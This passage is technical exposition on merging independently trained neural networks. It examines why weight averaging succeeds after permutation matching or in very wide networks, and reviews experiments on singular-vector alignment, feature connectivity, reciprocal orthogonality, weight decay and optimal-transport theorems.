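The same analysis offers an explanation for why wider networks are easier to merge. As Ito and colleagues widened VGG11 and ResNet20, three things changed:

- A smaller share of the directions were strong.
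- More of each hidden layer's input lay along the strong directions.
- After weight matching, R rose for the strong directions but fell for all directions together.

Wide networks therefore match better in the most important directions but worse overall. This suggests that matching a wide network aligns a few important directions and leaves many others unmatched. If widening helped because more neurons found exact counterparts, R for all directions should have risen, but it fell.

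Training settings can have a similar effect. Ito and colleagues tested learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.03 and weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights during training, from 0.00001 to 0.003. Increasing either one reduced the share of strong directions. The merged networks had the lowest loss when this share was small and the original networks performed well. This may explain why Ainsworth and colleagues could not match MNIST networks trained by SGD with too low a learning rate, although Ito and colleagues tested convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 rather than MNIST networks.

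### Activation matching and straight-through matching

Activation matching does not use the weights, but it aligns much the same directions as weight matching. In the experiments of Ito and colleagues, both methods raised R for the strong directions in nearly the same way. If the layer below already matches closely, pairing neurons with similar activations makes the two weight matrices produce similar outputs on the inputs that actually occur. The strong directions contribute most to those outputs, so activation matching should align them. Ito and colleagues conclude that activation matching probably works for the same reason as weight matching.

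This makes agreement between the two methods weaker evidence that they have independently found a neuron's counterpart. Both may choose the same partner because they rely on the same few shared directions.

Straight-through matching, by contrast, appreciably aligned the strong directions only in the plain networks trained on MNIST, where R was 0.211. For the same directions, R was 0.036 in VGG11, 0.013 in ResNet20 and 0.081 in the plain networks trained on Fashion-MNIST. The loss barriers were nevertheless low in all four settings. These results support Ito and colleagues' explanation of why pairings from straight-through matching carry over poorly to a third network.

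A low barrier therefore doesn't show that the strong directions of two networks' weights are aligned, let alone their neurons. The original method of Ainsworth and colleagues uses weight matching inside every step, so it might align the directions better than the Sinkhorn-based search that Ito and colleagues used.

### When averaging weights averages activations

Singular vectors describe weights. One can also ask what averaging the weights does to the activations inside the merged network. Zhou, Yang and colleagues investigated this in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* and found a simple regularity, which they call layerwise linear feature connectivity. Two networks have this property if, in every layer and at every fraction α along the line between them,

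c · h(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) = αh(θ_A) + (1 − α)h(θ_B),

where h is the layer's vector of activations and c is a positive number. At the midpoint, each neuron in the merged network has the average activity of the two neurons it came from, up to a common scale.

Zhou and colleagues tested the property on plain networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on ResNet20s with 32 times the standard width trained on CIFAR-10. They merged matched networks at α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. For each test image, they calculated the cosine similarity between the merged network's activations and the weighted average of the original networks' activations. The similarity was close to 1 in nearly every layer, and c was usually close to 1 too. Networks merged without matching did much worse.

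The original networks' activations were clearly less similar to each other than their average was to the merged activations. The two layers therefore still differed after matching, so the merge did not work simply because matching had made them identical.

If the property holds in the output layer, the merged network cannot make more mistakes than the two originals combined. When both originals give an image's true class the highest score, that class also has the highest average score, so the merged network can be wrong only where at least one original is wrong. Two networks with 5% error each could therefore still produce a merged network with up to 10% error.

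Not every merge has the property with c near 1. If two equally variable neurons correlate positively, averaging their activations removes at most half their variance. Jordan and colleagues measured more than tenfold drops in variance, so in those merges either c must be far from 1 or the property must fail altogether.

#### Two sufficient conditions

Zhou and colleagues prove that two conditions together guarantee the property with c equal to 1. They call them weak additivity and commutativity.

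Weak additivity requires that averaging two neurons' weighted sums before the ReLU gives the same result as averaging their outputs after it. This is true when both sums have the same sign. If they are 2 and −1, the ReLU of their average is 0.5, but the average of their ReLUs is 1. Exact weak additivity would therefore mean that matched neurons never have sums of opposite sign on the same input, which is a step towards neuron-level correspondence.

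Approximate weak additivity requires much less. If the weighted sums of matched neurons are jointly normal, with mean zero and equal variance, then in a wide layer the two ways of averaging give activation vectors with a cosine similarity of about 0.97 when the matched neurons correlate at 0.4, and still 0.93 when they are uncorrelated. Zhou and colleagues found that matching brought violations of weak additivity close to zero compared with those in unmatched networks, but a layer can come fairly close to satisfying the condition even with poorly matched neurons.

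Commutativity concerns the weights and the activations they receive. With W for a layer's weights and H for the activations of the layer below, the condition is

(W_A − W_B)(H_A − H_B) = 0,

where network B is already reordered. To see why this matters, compare the merged layer's weighted sums at the midpoint with the average of the originals' sums:

½(W_A H_A + W_B H_B) − ½(W_A + W_B) · ½(H_A + H_B) = ¼(W_A − W_B)(H_A − H_B).

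The right-hand side is the error from averaging the weights and the incoming activations separately. If it is zero, the merged layer computes the average of the two networks' weighted sums, and by weak additivity, applying the ReLU to that average gives the average of the two networks' ReLU outputs. The same argument then applies to the next layer. The first layer satisfies commutativity automatically because both networks receive the same input.

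The product of the weight difference and the activation difference can be zero because the weights agree, because the activations agree, or, when neither agrees, because the weight difference maps the activation difference to zero. Zhou and colleagues found that the product was negligible compared with both differences, so matched networks can satisfy commutativity even when their neurons differ in weights and activity.

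#### A dispute about commutativity

Zhou and colleagues use commutativity to explain why the matching methods work. On their account, weight matching shrinks W_A − W_B and activation matching shrinks H_A − H_B, so each method shrinks the product of the two differences. Neither method minimises that product directly, which would involve solving quadratic assignment problems.

Ito and colleagues object that weight matching barely shrinks the difference between the weights. Zhou and colleagues' second explanation is that a layer's activations occupy only a few dimensions, so two matrices need to agree only on those. Ito and colleagues reply that this helps only if the activations lie along the strong directions, since weight matching leaves the other directions unaligned. They add that if the matrices agreed exactly on these activations in every layer, the two networks would have identical hidden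 activations and the merge would succeed trivially.

The measured correlations show that real networks are not in that trivial situation. The two accounts are otherwise compatible, since activations that occupy few dimensions explain why different matrices can have similar effects, and the singular-vector analysis identifies which dimensions weight matching aligns. But commutativity may not require those directions to align. Zhou and colleagues also found layerwise linear feature connectivity in plain networks merged by the original straight-through method, though they did not measure R for those networks.

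#### Joining the two networks without averaging

Model stitching feeds the activations of one network's lower layers into another network's upper layers. It normally requires training an extra layer between the two to translate the activations. Zhou and colleagues report that stitching works without the extra layer for networks with layerwise linear feature connectivity.

This test replaces a whole layer of neurons with their partners at once, so it is tougher than averaging. It supports the claim that the layers carry similar information in similar directions. Its relevance to matching is less direct, because the networks with this property include copies split off from one partly trained network as well as networks matched after independent training. It also tests all the neurons together, so the next layer could depend on patterns spread across many of them.

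### Similar responses from different weights

A toy case shows how a small overlap in weights can produce a large overlap in responses. A neuron in A and its partner in B each have an incoming weight vector of length 1. A component along a shared direction accounts for 20% of each vector's squared length. The rest of each vector is perpendicular to both the shared direction and the rest of the other vector.

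The two vectors therefore have a cosine similarity of 0.2. If the neuron's partner before matching was perpendicular to it, matching multiplied the distance between the neuron and its partner by √(1 − 0.2), a reduction of only 11%.

Now suppose the inputs have a variance of 100 along the shared direction and 1 along every other. The shared part of each neuron's response has a variance of 0.2 × 100 = 20, and the private part has a variance of 0.8. The responses therefore correlate at

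20 / (20 + 0.8) = 0.96.

With equal variance in every direction, the correlation would be 0.2. The typical measured value of 0.4 requires only 2.7 times as much variance along the shared direction, so the inputs need not be as concentrated as those in the toy case.

Neurons with a correlation of 0.96 may still not be counterparts, because every possible pair would correlate this strongly if all the neurons overlapped equally with the shared direction.

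### Similar layers from different neurons

Another toy case concerns what the next layer receives when neurons are weakly correlated. Each layer has 100 neurons, each with a variance of 1. A common signal accounts for 40% of each neuron's variance, always with the same sign, and an independent remainder accounts for the other 60%. Each neuron in A therefore has a correlation of 0.4 with its partner in B.

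Suppose the next layer reads the mean of the 100 neurons. The common signal keeps its variance of 0.4, but the remainders partly cancel, which leaves a variance of 0.6/100 = 0.006. The means of the two layers therefore correlate at

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.006) = 0.985.

Merging these layers does no harm. Averaging a matched pair with a correlation of 0.4 preserves the common signal and halves the variance of the remainders, from 0.6 to 0.3. The merged neuron therefore loses 30% of its variance, as the variance formula predicts, but all of the loss comes from remainders that the next layer was already averaging out.

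No neuron in this example has a counterpart, because every neuron in A correlates at 0.4 with every neuron in B, and all 100! pairings work equally well. If there were several common signals, each carried by its own group of neurons, matching would have to pair each neuron with one from the corresponding group, but which one would not matter. A random permutation would then fail and a good one would succeed, as in real merging experiments.

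In this example, replacing one neuron in A with its partner badly distorts that neuron's activity. Replacing all 100 also changes their mean activity, but the variance of that change is only 3% of the variance of the mean. Successfully exchanging a large group of neurons, as in the experiments proposed earlier, would therefore not show that its members correspond one by one.

Correspondence between layers can thus be enough for a merge to succeed, even when the paired neurons are quite different. In the measurements, neurons are weakly correlated, strong directions are partly aligned, and the merged networks work. Layer-level correspondence fits these results better than the idea that each seed produces the same neurons in a different order.

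### Remainders that matter and directions with few neurons

The second toy case assumes that the remainders are noise, but some may carry information that the task needs. Suppose one neuron in A also helps to detect a rare class, and its partner in B does not. Averaging halves both the incoming weights that pick up the pattern and the outgoing weights that pass it on, so if the neuron stays active, its contribution reaches the next layer at a quarter of its original strength. No other neuron makes up for this unless B detects the class elsewhere in the layer.

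*Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) describes a condition called layerwise exponentially weighted connectivity, under which both networks' entire signals shrink in this way, by half at every layer at the midpoint. A uniform reduction preserves the relative sizes of the output scores, but losing one class's signal changes them. This may explain why a merged network can have a low average loss and still make more mistakes on particular inputs.

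A shared direction can also come from neurons that match. An output direction of length 1 could have 512 entries of about 0.044 each, so that every neuron contributes a little, or it could have four entries of 0.5 and zeros elsewhere. In the second case, aligning the direction requires pairing those four neurons with the four that carry it in the other network. R does not distinguish the two cases, because it depends on how well the directions agree and not on how many neurons they involve.

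Li and colleagues found close matches in early layers, which makes the concentrated case plausible for at least some directions. To check this, one could count how many neurons account for most of each strong direction, then test whether those neurons also have the highest activation correlations with their partners.

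## Averaging wide networks without matching

A successful merge is evidence of corresponding neurons only if the merge would have failed with the wrong neurons paired. One can check this by averaging two networks without reordering either, or after shuffling both at random. Such averages usually fail at standard width, as the unmatched ResNet50s did on ImageNet, but they can succeed in very wide networks.

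### Merging with no permutation or a random one

In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada, Chijiwa and Kumagai trained pairs of networks from different seeds at increasing widths and averaged each pair without reordering the neurons. Their widest plain networks had three hidden layers of 8,192 neurons, 16 times the usual 512. They also widened VGG-11 by up to 16 times and ResNet-20 by up to 32 times. For networks with BatchNorm, they recomputed its statistics after merging, as Jordan and colleagues had done.

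The accuracy of the unmatched merges rose steadily with width until it was close to that of the original networks. The table gives the midpoint barriers for the widest networks, as the mean and standard deviation of three merges. The accuracy barrier is how many percentage points the merged network's accuracy falls below the average of the two originals.

| | Accuracy barrier: unmatched | Accuracy barrier: weight matching | Loss barrier: unmatched | Loss barrier: weight matching |
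|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, MNIST | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.1 | 0.013 ± 0.004 | −0.003 ± 0.003 |
| Plain network, Fashion-MNIST | 2.5 ± 0.7 | 4.9 ± 4.4 | 0.056 ± 0.014 | 0.155 ± 0.111 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 1.3 ± 1.6 | 7.0 ± 3.7 | 0.066 ± 0.054 | 0.177 ± 0.039 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2.7 ± 1.5 | 5.1 ± 2.9 | 0.087 ± 0.051 | 0.173 ± 0.099 |

The unmatched MNIST and VGG-11 networks are connected on average by the 2% cutoff that Frankle and colleagues used, and the other two kinds narrowly miss it. The average barrier was lower after weight matching on MNIST and higher in the other rows, but three merges per row are too few to show that matching does harm. Matching clearly helped at smaller widths, and its advantage shrank as the networks became wider.

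Leaving the neurons in their original order amounts to pairing them at random. The initial weights are random, so a neuron's counterpart in the other network, if it has one, could be anywhere in the layer. In a layer of 8,192 neurons, only one neuron on average would be paired with its counterpart. Ito's team also shuffled both networks at random before averaging them. When the networks were wide enough, accuracy stayed high whichever permutations they used, and the loss barrier was almost the same as after weight matching.

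Researchers had commonly assumed that width helps because a wider layer has more possible orderings, which makes a good one more likely to exist. The unmatched merges involve no search for an ordering, so width must also help in some other way.

Width alone may explain part of the trend reported by Sharma and colleagues, who found that matching through a third network works better as width increases and took this as evidence for the strong reading of the conjecture. Barriers between wide networks also fall without any matching. A comparison with randomly permuted networks of the same width would separate the effect of matching from the effect of width.

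### Recalibrating the loss

The loss barriers in the table are small only because Ito's team adjusted the networks' confidence before measuring the loss. A classifier computes a score for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Multiplying every score by the same positive number, the inverse temperature, changes the network's confidence but not its predicted class. Ito's team chose this number for each network using 20% of the test set and measured the loss on the remaining 80%.

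Without the adjustment, the merged networks had a higher loss than the originals, even at widths where their accuracy was about the same. By the original definition of the loss barrier, then, these networks are not linearly connected. But the adjustment cannot make a bad merge look good, because a single multiplier cannot correct any wrong prediction, and the accuracy barriers are the same with or without it.

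### An example with four neurons

Averaging can work without matching when each neuron that one network uses is unused in the other. For example, suppose networks A and B each have inputs x₁ and x₂, one hidden layer of four neurons, and an output score for each of two classes. Network A uses only neurons 1 and 2, and network B uses only neurons 3 and 4. All the weights of the unused neurons are zero.

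- In A, neuron 1 computes ReLU(x₁) and passes it to the first class, and neuron 2 computes ReLU(x₂) and passes it to the second.
- In B, neuron 3 computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and passes it to the first class, and neuron 4 computes ReLU(2x₂) and passes it to the second.

All the outgoing weights that are in use equal 1. For the input (5, 2), the activations are:

| | Network A | Network B | Merged network |
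|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Neuron 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Neuron 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A's scores are 5 and 2, so it predicts the first class. B's scores are 3 and 4, so it predicts the second. An ensemble that adds the scores gets 8 and 6, so it predicts the first.

Averaging the weights halves every active neuron's incoming weights, because its partner's are zero. This halves the activations, as the last column shows. Averaging also halves the outgoing weights, so each contribution reaches the output at a quarter of its original size. The merged network's scores are (2.5 + 1.5)/2 = 2 and (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5, a quarter of 8 and 6. It therefore predicts the same class as the ensemble, although the merge paired no two active neurons.

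The merged network is less confident, however. Averaging the original scores gives 4 and 3, which softmax turns into a probability of 73% for the first class. The merged scores of 2 and 1.5 give 62%. Recalibration doubles the merged scores, which restores the 73%.

Matching would instead reorder B so that its neuron 3 is paired with A's neuron 1 and its neuron 4 with A's neuron 2. The merged neurons then compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂/2) and ReLU(1.5x₂), and the scores are 4 and 3, with no loss of confidence. Both merges choose the same class, so we can't tell from their accuracy on this input whether the paired neurons resemble each other.

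### The layerwise formula

Ito's team describe this behaviour in deeper networks with a condition called layerwise exponentially weighted connectivity. Let h_ℓ(θ) be the activations of layer ℓ in a network with weights θ, and let λ be network A's share of the average. The condition requires, for every layer and every λ between 0 and 1, that

h_ℓ(λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B) = λ^ℓ h_ℓ(θ_A) + (1 − λ)^ℓ h_ℓ(θ_B).

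Each layer of the merged network then carries the sum of both original signals, and each signal shrinks by a further factor at every layer. At the midpoint between the two networks, this factor is ½, so in a network with three hidden layers and an output layer, the final scores are 1/16 of the sum of the original scores, or 1/8 of their average. Because of this shrinkage, the loss barrier remains until the scores are rescaled.

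Two conditions together guarantee the formula for networks without constants. The first is weak additivity, the condition from the previous section that averaging before or after the ReLU gives the same result. The second is reciprocal orthogonality, which requires in every layer after the first that

W_A h_B = 0 and W_B h_A = 0,

where W is a layer's weight matrix and h is the activation vector of the layer below. Each network's weights must give zero when they act on the other network's activations.

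The proof goes layer by layer. The first layer receives the same input in all three networks, so weak additivity alone gives the formula there. Now suppose it holds for layer ℓ − 1. The merged network's weighted sums in layer ℓ are

(λW_A + (1 − λ)W_B)(λ^(ℓ−1) h_A + (1 − λ)^(ℓ−1) h_B).

Multiplying this out gives four terms. Two contain W_A h_B and W_B h_A, which are zero by reciprocal orthogonality. The other two are λ^ℓ W_A h_A and (1 − λ)^ℓ W_B h_B, the original networks' weighted sums, scaled down. By weak additivity, the ReLU acts on these two terms separately, which gives the formula for layer ℓ.

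In the four-neuron example, reciprocal orthogonality holds because A's outgoing weights are zero on the neurons that B uses, and vice versa. Weak additivity holds because at most one of the two weighted sums is nonzero at each position.

As λ moves away from the midpoint, the merged network quickly comes to resemble one of the originals. With λ = 0.75 and four layers, A's scores count 3⁴ = 81 times as much as B's. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* reports a different property for matched networks, layerwise linear feature connectivity, under which A's scores would count only three times as much. The explanations for the two properties also conflict. The earlier explanation, for layerwise linear feature connectivity, relies on (W_A − W_B)(h_A − h_B) being zero, which is easiest when the networks are alike. Under reciprocal orthogonality, this product equals W_A h_A + W_B h_B, the sum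 of the two networks' own signals. Ito's team confirmed that the product was far from zero in nearly every layer of their unmatched networks.

### Evidence that real networks behave this way

In the widest networks, only a small minority of neurons were strongly active. Most were nearly silent, which Ito's team defined as having a weighted sum whose mean square was below a hundredth of the largest in the layer. As width grew, the share of nearly silent neurons rose, and the strongly active neurons of the two networks coincided less often.

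If 5% of the 8,192 neurons in each network were strongly active, about 410, and their positions were unrelated, only about 20 positions would be strongly active in both networks by chance. Averaging would pair each of the other 390 or so strongly active neurons in each network with a nearly silent one, as in the example.

Low overlap makes weak additivity more accurate. Ito's team found that, in wide networks, averaging before the ReLU and averaging after it gave vectors with a cosine similarity above the 0.93 expected for unrelated neurons, so high dimension alone does not explain the agreement.

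The test of reciprocal orthogonality fed one network's activations into the other's next layer. In every layer except the first, the response became weaker with width, relative to the layer's response to its own network's activations. The merged network's output scores had a cosine similarity close to 1 with the average of the original networks' scores. Activations shrank exponentially with depth in the plain networks, as the formula predicts, but not in VGG-11 and ResNet-20, presumably because BatchNorm restored their size.

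Ito's team tested a simpler explanation, that very wide networks tolerate any change to their weights of this size. They moved a trained network in a random direction by the distance separating it from its partner, and in wide networks this hardly affected accuracy or loss. But a random change of fixed total size is spread over so many weights that it barely alters the hidden activations, and the activations of two separately trained networks were not as similar to each other. General tolerance also would not explain why the merged network's loss stays high until the network is recalibrated.

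### The weight-decay test

Ito's team used a weight decay of 0.003 in their main experiments. When they lowered it to 0.0001, large barriers returned for VGG-11 and ResNet-20 even in wide networks, so width is not enough by itself. The layerwise formula failed in the deeper layers of these networks, and neither weak additivity nor reciprocal orthogonality held.

They attribute this to the number of strong directions in the weight matrices, which weight decay reduces. When there are few strong directions, one network's activations are likely to miss the ones that the other network's weights respond to. They add that a layer with few strong directions can still have many active neurons, since a single direction can involve every neuron in the layer, but in their experiments the two numbers varied together.

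Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025), in *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, prove a related result that shows another way in which weight decay could matter. Their simplest case is a linear model trained by gradient descent with learning rate η and weight decay ω. After t steps, its weights are

θ_t = (1 − ηω)^t θ_0 + a combination of the training inputs.

The second term contributes nothing to the output for an input perpendicular to all the training inputs. Only what remains of the random initial weights θ_0 contributes, and weight decay shrinks it exponentially. Adding the weights of two models trained on mutually perpendicular inputs therefore leaves each model's predictions almost intact. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori extend the result to certain deeper networks under further assumptions.

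The same arithmetic suggests why weight decays of 0.003 and 0.0001 give such different results. Ito's team trained their convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with a learning rate of 0.4 and batches of 500 images for up to 100 passes over the data, or about 10,000 updates. Under plain SGD at a constant learning rate, a weight decay of 0.0001 would shrink the contribution of the initial weights to about 67% of its original size, and 0.003 would shrink it to less than 0.001%. Momentum or a falling learning rate would change these figures, but the difference would still be large. Leftover random weights would respond to almost any activations, including the other network's, which would break reciprocal orthogonality.

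The theorems do not cover networks trained on the same task from different seeds, because both networks receive the same kind of input. When Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori trained two networks on one task and added their weights, the merged network performed poorly. The networks' hidden layers had only 1,000 and 100 neurons, so this does not contradict the merges of much wider networks, but those merges still lack a proof.

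### How far the control reaches

The control succeeds under unusual conditions. Widening every layer of ResNet-20 by a factor of 32 gives it about a thousand times as many weights. The datasets are small. The hardest is CIFAR-100, where widening also removed the barriers. The barriers return with a weight decay of 0.0001, a common choice for image classifiers. The optimiser matters too. With Sophia, which also uses estimates of the loss's curvature, widening shrank the barriers but left clear ones for every network except the plain networks on MNIST. Ito's team did not retune the other training settings for Sophia.

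Under these conditions, a low barrier after matching is no evidence that the matched neurons correspond, because a random pairing gives a barrier about as low. This conclusion does not directly apply to merges where random pairings fail, such as those of standard-width networks on ImageNet.

Weight matching also doesn't seem to exploit silent neurons, even in wide networks. When Ito's team applied it, it paired most of the strongly active neurons in one network with strongly active neurons in the other. Networks with similar weights cannot be reciprocally orthogonal, so merges after weight matching probably work through the aligned directions described in the previous section.

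### Choosing a permutation that keeps networks apart

A later experiment shows that neurons need not correspond even when a merge at standard width requires a carefully chosen permutation. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, searched for permutations that stop the two networks from interfering with each other. For each hidden layer, they look for the permutation P that minimises the average over inputs of

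‖W_A P h_B‖² + ‖W_B Pᵀ h_A‖²,

where h is the layer's activation vector and W is the next layer's weight matrix. The first term measures how strongly A's weights respond to B's reordered activations, and the second measures the reverse. The sum is small when B's active neurons land in positions from which A's next layer reads little, or where their effects cancel. Nothing in it rewards pairing neurons that respond alike.

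Each layer's search is a quadratic assignment problem, but it does not depend on the permutations chosen for other layers. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai solve it approximately by allowing blends of permutations during the search and rounding to a single permutation at the end. A second version uses the layer's incoming weights instead of its activations, so the search needs no data. The table compares the test accuracy of this version and weight matching, which also needs no data. Each figure is the mean over three pairs of networks.

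| | Original networks | Unmatched merge | Weight matching | Permutation against interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, MNIST | 97.6% | 93.4% | 97.6% | 96.7% |
| Plain network, Fashion-MNIST | 87.9% | 72.5% | 82.9% | 85.5% |
| VGG-11, standard width, CIFAR-10 | 86.7% | 60.9% | 80.4% | 87.1% |
| ResNet-20, 16 times wider, CIFAR-10 | 91.9% | 82.8% | 85.3% | 89.5% |
| VGG-11, twice as wide, CIFAR-100 | 65.6% | 37.9% | 54.2% | 65.0% |
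| ResNet-20, 32 times wider, CIFAR-100 | 74.5% | 61.4% | 61.4% | 70.2% |

The plain networks had the standard 512 neurons per layer. Weight matching was better on MNIST, but the permutation chosen to reduce interference was better everywhere else. For VGG-11 at standard width, this permutation produced a merged network as accurate as the originals, while the unmatched merge was about 26 points less accurate. The choice of permutation clearly mattered for that merge, even though the permutation was not chosen to pair similar neurons. A large improvement over random pairing is therefore not enough to show correspondence either. We also need to know what the permutation was chosen to achieve.

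These experiments again used a weight decay of 0.003, which may also have lowered accuracy. The original ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 reached 91.9%, whereas Jordan and colleagues obtained 94.4% from merged ResNet-20s half as wide. Whether the method works with weaker weight decay is still unknown.

Ito and colleagues also merged two ResNet-20 networks trained on different classes, one on the first five classes of CIFAR-10 and the other on the last five. Each of the five outputs stood for one class from each group. They added the reordered weights instead of averaging them, which avoids the shrinkage because each network's weights keep their full size. With permutations computed from activations, the merged network classified 83.3% of the combined test images correctly, compared with 79.5% for an ensemble of the two originals. Weight matching gave a less accurate merge than no permutation, both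 here and in two similar tests. The two networks may still share simple features in their early layers, even though they learned to recognise different kinds of object.

Avoiding interference could also explain how straight-through matching gave low barriers for wide VGG11 and ResNet20 networks without aligning their strong directions. The method searches only for a low loss, so it could have found permutations that keep the networks from interfering with each other. One test would be to feed each network's activations into the other's next layer after merging. The response should be weak if the networks coexist and strong if their neurons match.

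## Mathematical results on when a good matching exists

Permutations that avoid interference make merging work without pairing similar neurons. Most theorems about matching instead concern permutations that pair neurons with nearly the same weights. They show that such pairs exist when layers are wide enough, but for a statistical reason that does not require any neuron to have its own counterpart in the other network.

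### A layer as a sample of neurons

Suppose each neuron in a layer is drawn independently from a probability distribution over incoming weights. The architecture, data and training procedure determine this distribution, and the seed determines only which neurons are drawn. Two seeds then give two samples of m neurons from the same distribution.

Matching the two layers is a problem in optimal transport, the study of the most efficient ways to move one distribution onto another. If we score each pairing by the mean squared distance between partners, the square root of the lowest possible score is one version of the Wasserstein distance between the samples. As m grows, both samples approach the underlying distribution, so the distance between them falls towards zero.

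In the simplest case, each neuron has a single weight between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The best pairing matches the neurons by the rank of their weights. With five neurons, A might have the weights 0.12, 0.35, 0.41, 0.78 and 0.90, and B the weights 0.08, 0.22, 0.55, 0.63 and 0.97. The paired weights then differ by 0.04 to 0.15.

In a sorted sample of m weights, the weight a fraction p of the way up has a variance of about p(1 − p)/m. The gap between weights of the same rank in two independent samples has twice that variance, so its typical size shrinks as 1/√m. Averaged over all ranks, the gap is about 0.44/√m, or 0.044 for 100 neurons and 0.0044 for 10,000.

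A neuron with d weights is a point in d dimensions. If we divide a cube of side 1 into m equal cells, each cell has side m^(−1/d), and the nearest neuron in the other sample is typically about that far away. In three or more dimensions, the gaps in the best one-to-one pairing shrink at the same rate. The table shows how many times wider a layer must become to halve these gaps.

| Dimensions | Growth in width needed to halve the gap |
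|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times |
| 3 | 8 times |
| 10 | 1,024 times |
| 784 (the pixels of an MNIST image) | about 10^236 times |

### Close partners without counterparts

In this model, every neuron eventually has a partner as close as we like, but nothing determines that partner in advance. If we retrain B with a new seed, each neuron in A gets a new partner at about the same distance.

A neuron's assigned partner isn't distinctive either. With 10,000 one-weight neurons, roughly 90 neurons in B are closer to a typical neuron in A than its assigned partner is. This happens because A may by chance have a few dozen more neurons than B below some value, which shifts the ranks of the neurons above that value. In ten dimensions, the second-nearest neuron is on average only about 10% farther away than the nearest.

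The rest of layer A is also a sample from the same distribution, so a neuron's nearest neighbour in its own layer should be about as close as its nearest neighbour in B. So in a real network, if a neuron's partner in B resembles it no more than some other neuron in A does, the partner is probably just a neighbour rather than a true counterpart.

Matching through a third network would also work in very wide layers. Matching A to C and then C to B would usually pick a different neuron than matching A to B directly, but one that is still close. This fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that indirect barriers shrink with width, and it shows that their result does not require each neuron to have a unique counterpart.

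In this model, the two networks share only the distribution, so how much we can infer about their neurons depends on its shape. If it consists of a few distinct clusters, each seed produces the same kinds of neuron, and a good matching pairs neurons of the same kind. If the distribution is smooth, the neurons don't fall into distinct kinds that a matching could recover.

### Trained networks with one hidden layer

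Ferbach, Goujaud and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport*, turn the sampling argument into a theorem about trained networks. Their network has one hidden layer of N neurons and averages their contributions:

f(x) = (1/N) Σ aᵢσ(wᵢ · x).

In the mean-field regime, each of the N neurons supplies only 1/N of the output, so it has little effect on how the others train. Each neuron's training depends on the output of the whole network, which is nearly the same for every seed when the network is very wide. The neurons therefore evolve almost independently, and after a given amount of training they resemble independent draws from a distribution that does not depend on the seed.

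The theorem lets us choose an error tolerance and a probability of failure. If the layer is wide enough, and the training steps are small enough for that width, then outside that probability of failure there is a permutation of B for which

| f(x; merged) − [t f(x; A) + (1 − t) f(x; B)] | ≤ tolerance

for almost every input x and every fraction t along the line. With squared error, the loss barrier is then also below any level chosen in advance.

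The two networks must start from weights drawn independently from the same distribution and train for the same length of time. The basic version also requires a bounded nonlinearity, which excludes ReLU, though Ferbach and colleagues describe a way to relax this. The theorem does not require the networks to have learned the task well, because it compares the merged network's outputs with those of the originals.

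### From one layer to the next

A second hidden layer is harder to match because each of its neurons has one incoming weight for every neuron in the first layer. Widening the first layer improves the matches there, but it also increases the number of dimensions in which the second layer's neurons must match.

Ferbach and colleagues avoid this by grouping neurons:

1. Match the first layer, then divide it into groups of neurons with nearly equal activations.
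2. For each second-layer neuron, add up the incoming weights from each group. The neurons in a group carry almost the same signal, so only these sums matter.
3. Match the second-layer neurons by their sums. The number of dimensions is now the number of groups, m̃, which can be much smaller than the layer's actual width.
4. Group the second-layer neurons in the same way and continue to the next layer.

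Errors accumulate along the way. Let E_ℓ bound the mean squared error per neuron in layer ℓ, measured from a common pattern in which all members of a group have equal activations. The bound covers network A, the reordered B and every network on the line between them. For the next layer, the argument gives

E_ℓ₊₁ = 2C₂E_ℓ + 2C₁m̃_ℓF_ℓ,

where F_ℓ bounds the mean squared size of the common pattern, C₁ the error in matching the new layer's weights, and C₂ how strongly that layer can amplify its input. The first term is the inherited error and the second is the new matching error.

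For independent, normally distributed weights, the width that guarantees an error of ε is roughly

m̃_ℓ = (T_ℓ/ε)^(m̃_ℓ₋₁),

where T_ℓ is a constant and m̃₀ is the number of inputs. The width required in one layer becomes the exponent in the next. If we ignore the constants, a network with five inputs and ε = 0.1 needs 10^5 neurons in its first hidden layer and 10^100,000 in its second.

A better matching algorithm would not help much. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if the neurons are independent draws from a distribution with bounded density, and the inputs vary in all n dimensions, the expected squared gap between the matched layers' weighted sums is at least a constant times m^(−2/n), even with the best permutation. However, this bound limits how similar matched neurons can be, and a merge can succeed without similar neurons.

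### Neurons that vary in few dimensions

The required widths are smaller if training concentrates the weights in a few directions. When most of the variation lies in k dimensions, Ferbach and colleagues replace the exponent with k. This improvement holds only up to a certain width, beyond which the small remaining variation in other directions matters. Under a further assumption about how much each layer amplifies its input, the required width no longer grows very rapidly from layer to layer.

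They tested the role of dimension on plain MNIST networks with three hidden layers of 512 neurons, trained by SGD at learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.1. They measured the dimension of a matrix S as tr(S)²/tr(S²), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. This equals k when the variance is spread evenly over k directions and there is none in the others. Barriers were generally higher when the dimension was higher, though the relation was less clear at the highest learning rate. They also ran experiments with Adam but did not report the results, which were unclear.

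They also modified weight matching so that a difference between two neurons' weights counts only to the extent that it affects their response to typical activations from the layer below. This version clearly outperformed ordinary weight matching at every learning rate they tried with SGD. The result agrees with the singular-vector analysis of Ito and colleagues, in which a few directions that carry large inputs matter much more than the rest.

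When neurons are drawn from a smooth distribution over few dimensions, each has many close neighbours. This makes it easier to find a good partner for each neuron, but it also makes that partner less distinctive and leaves more matchings that are equally good.

### Students of the same teacher

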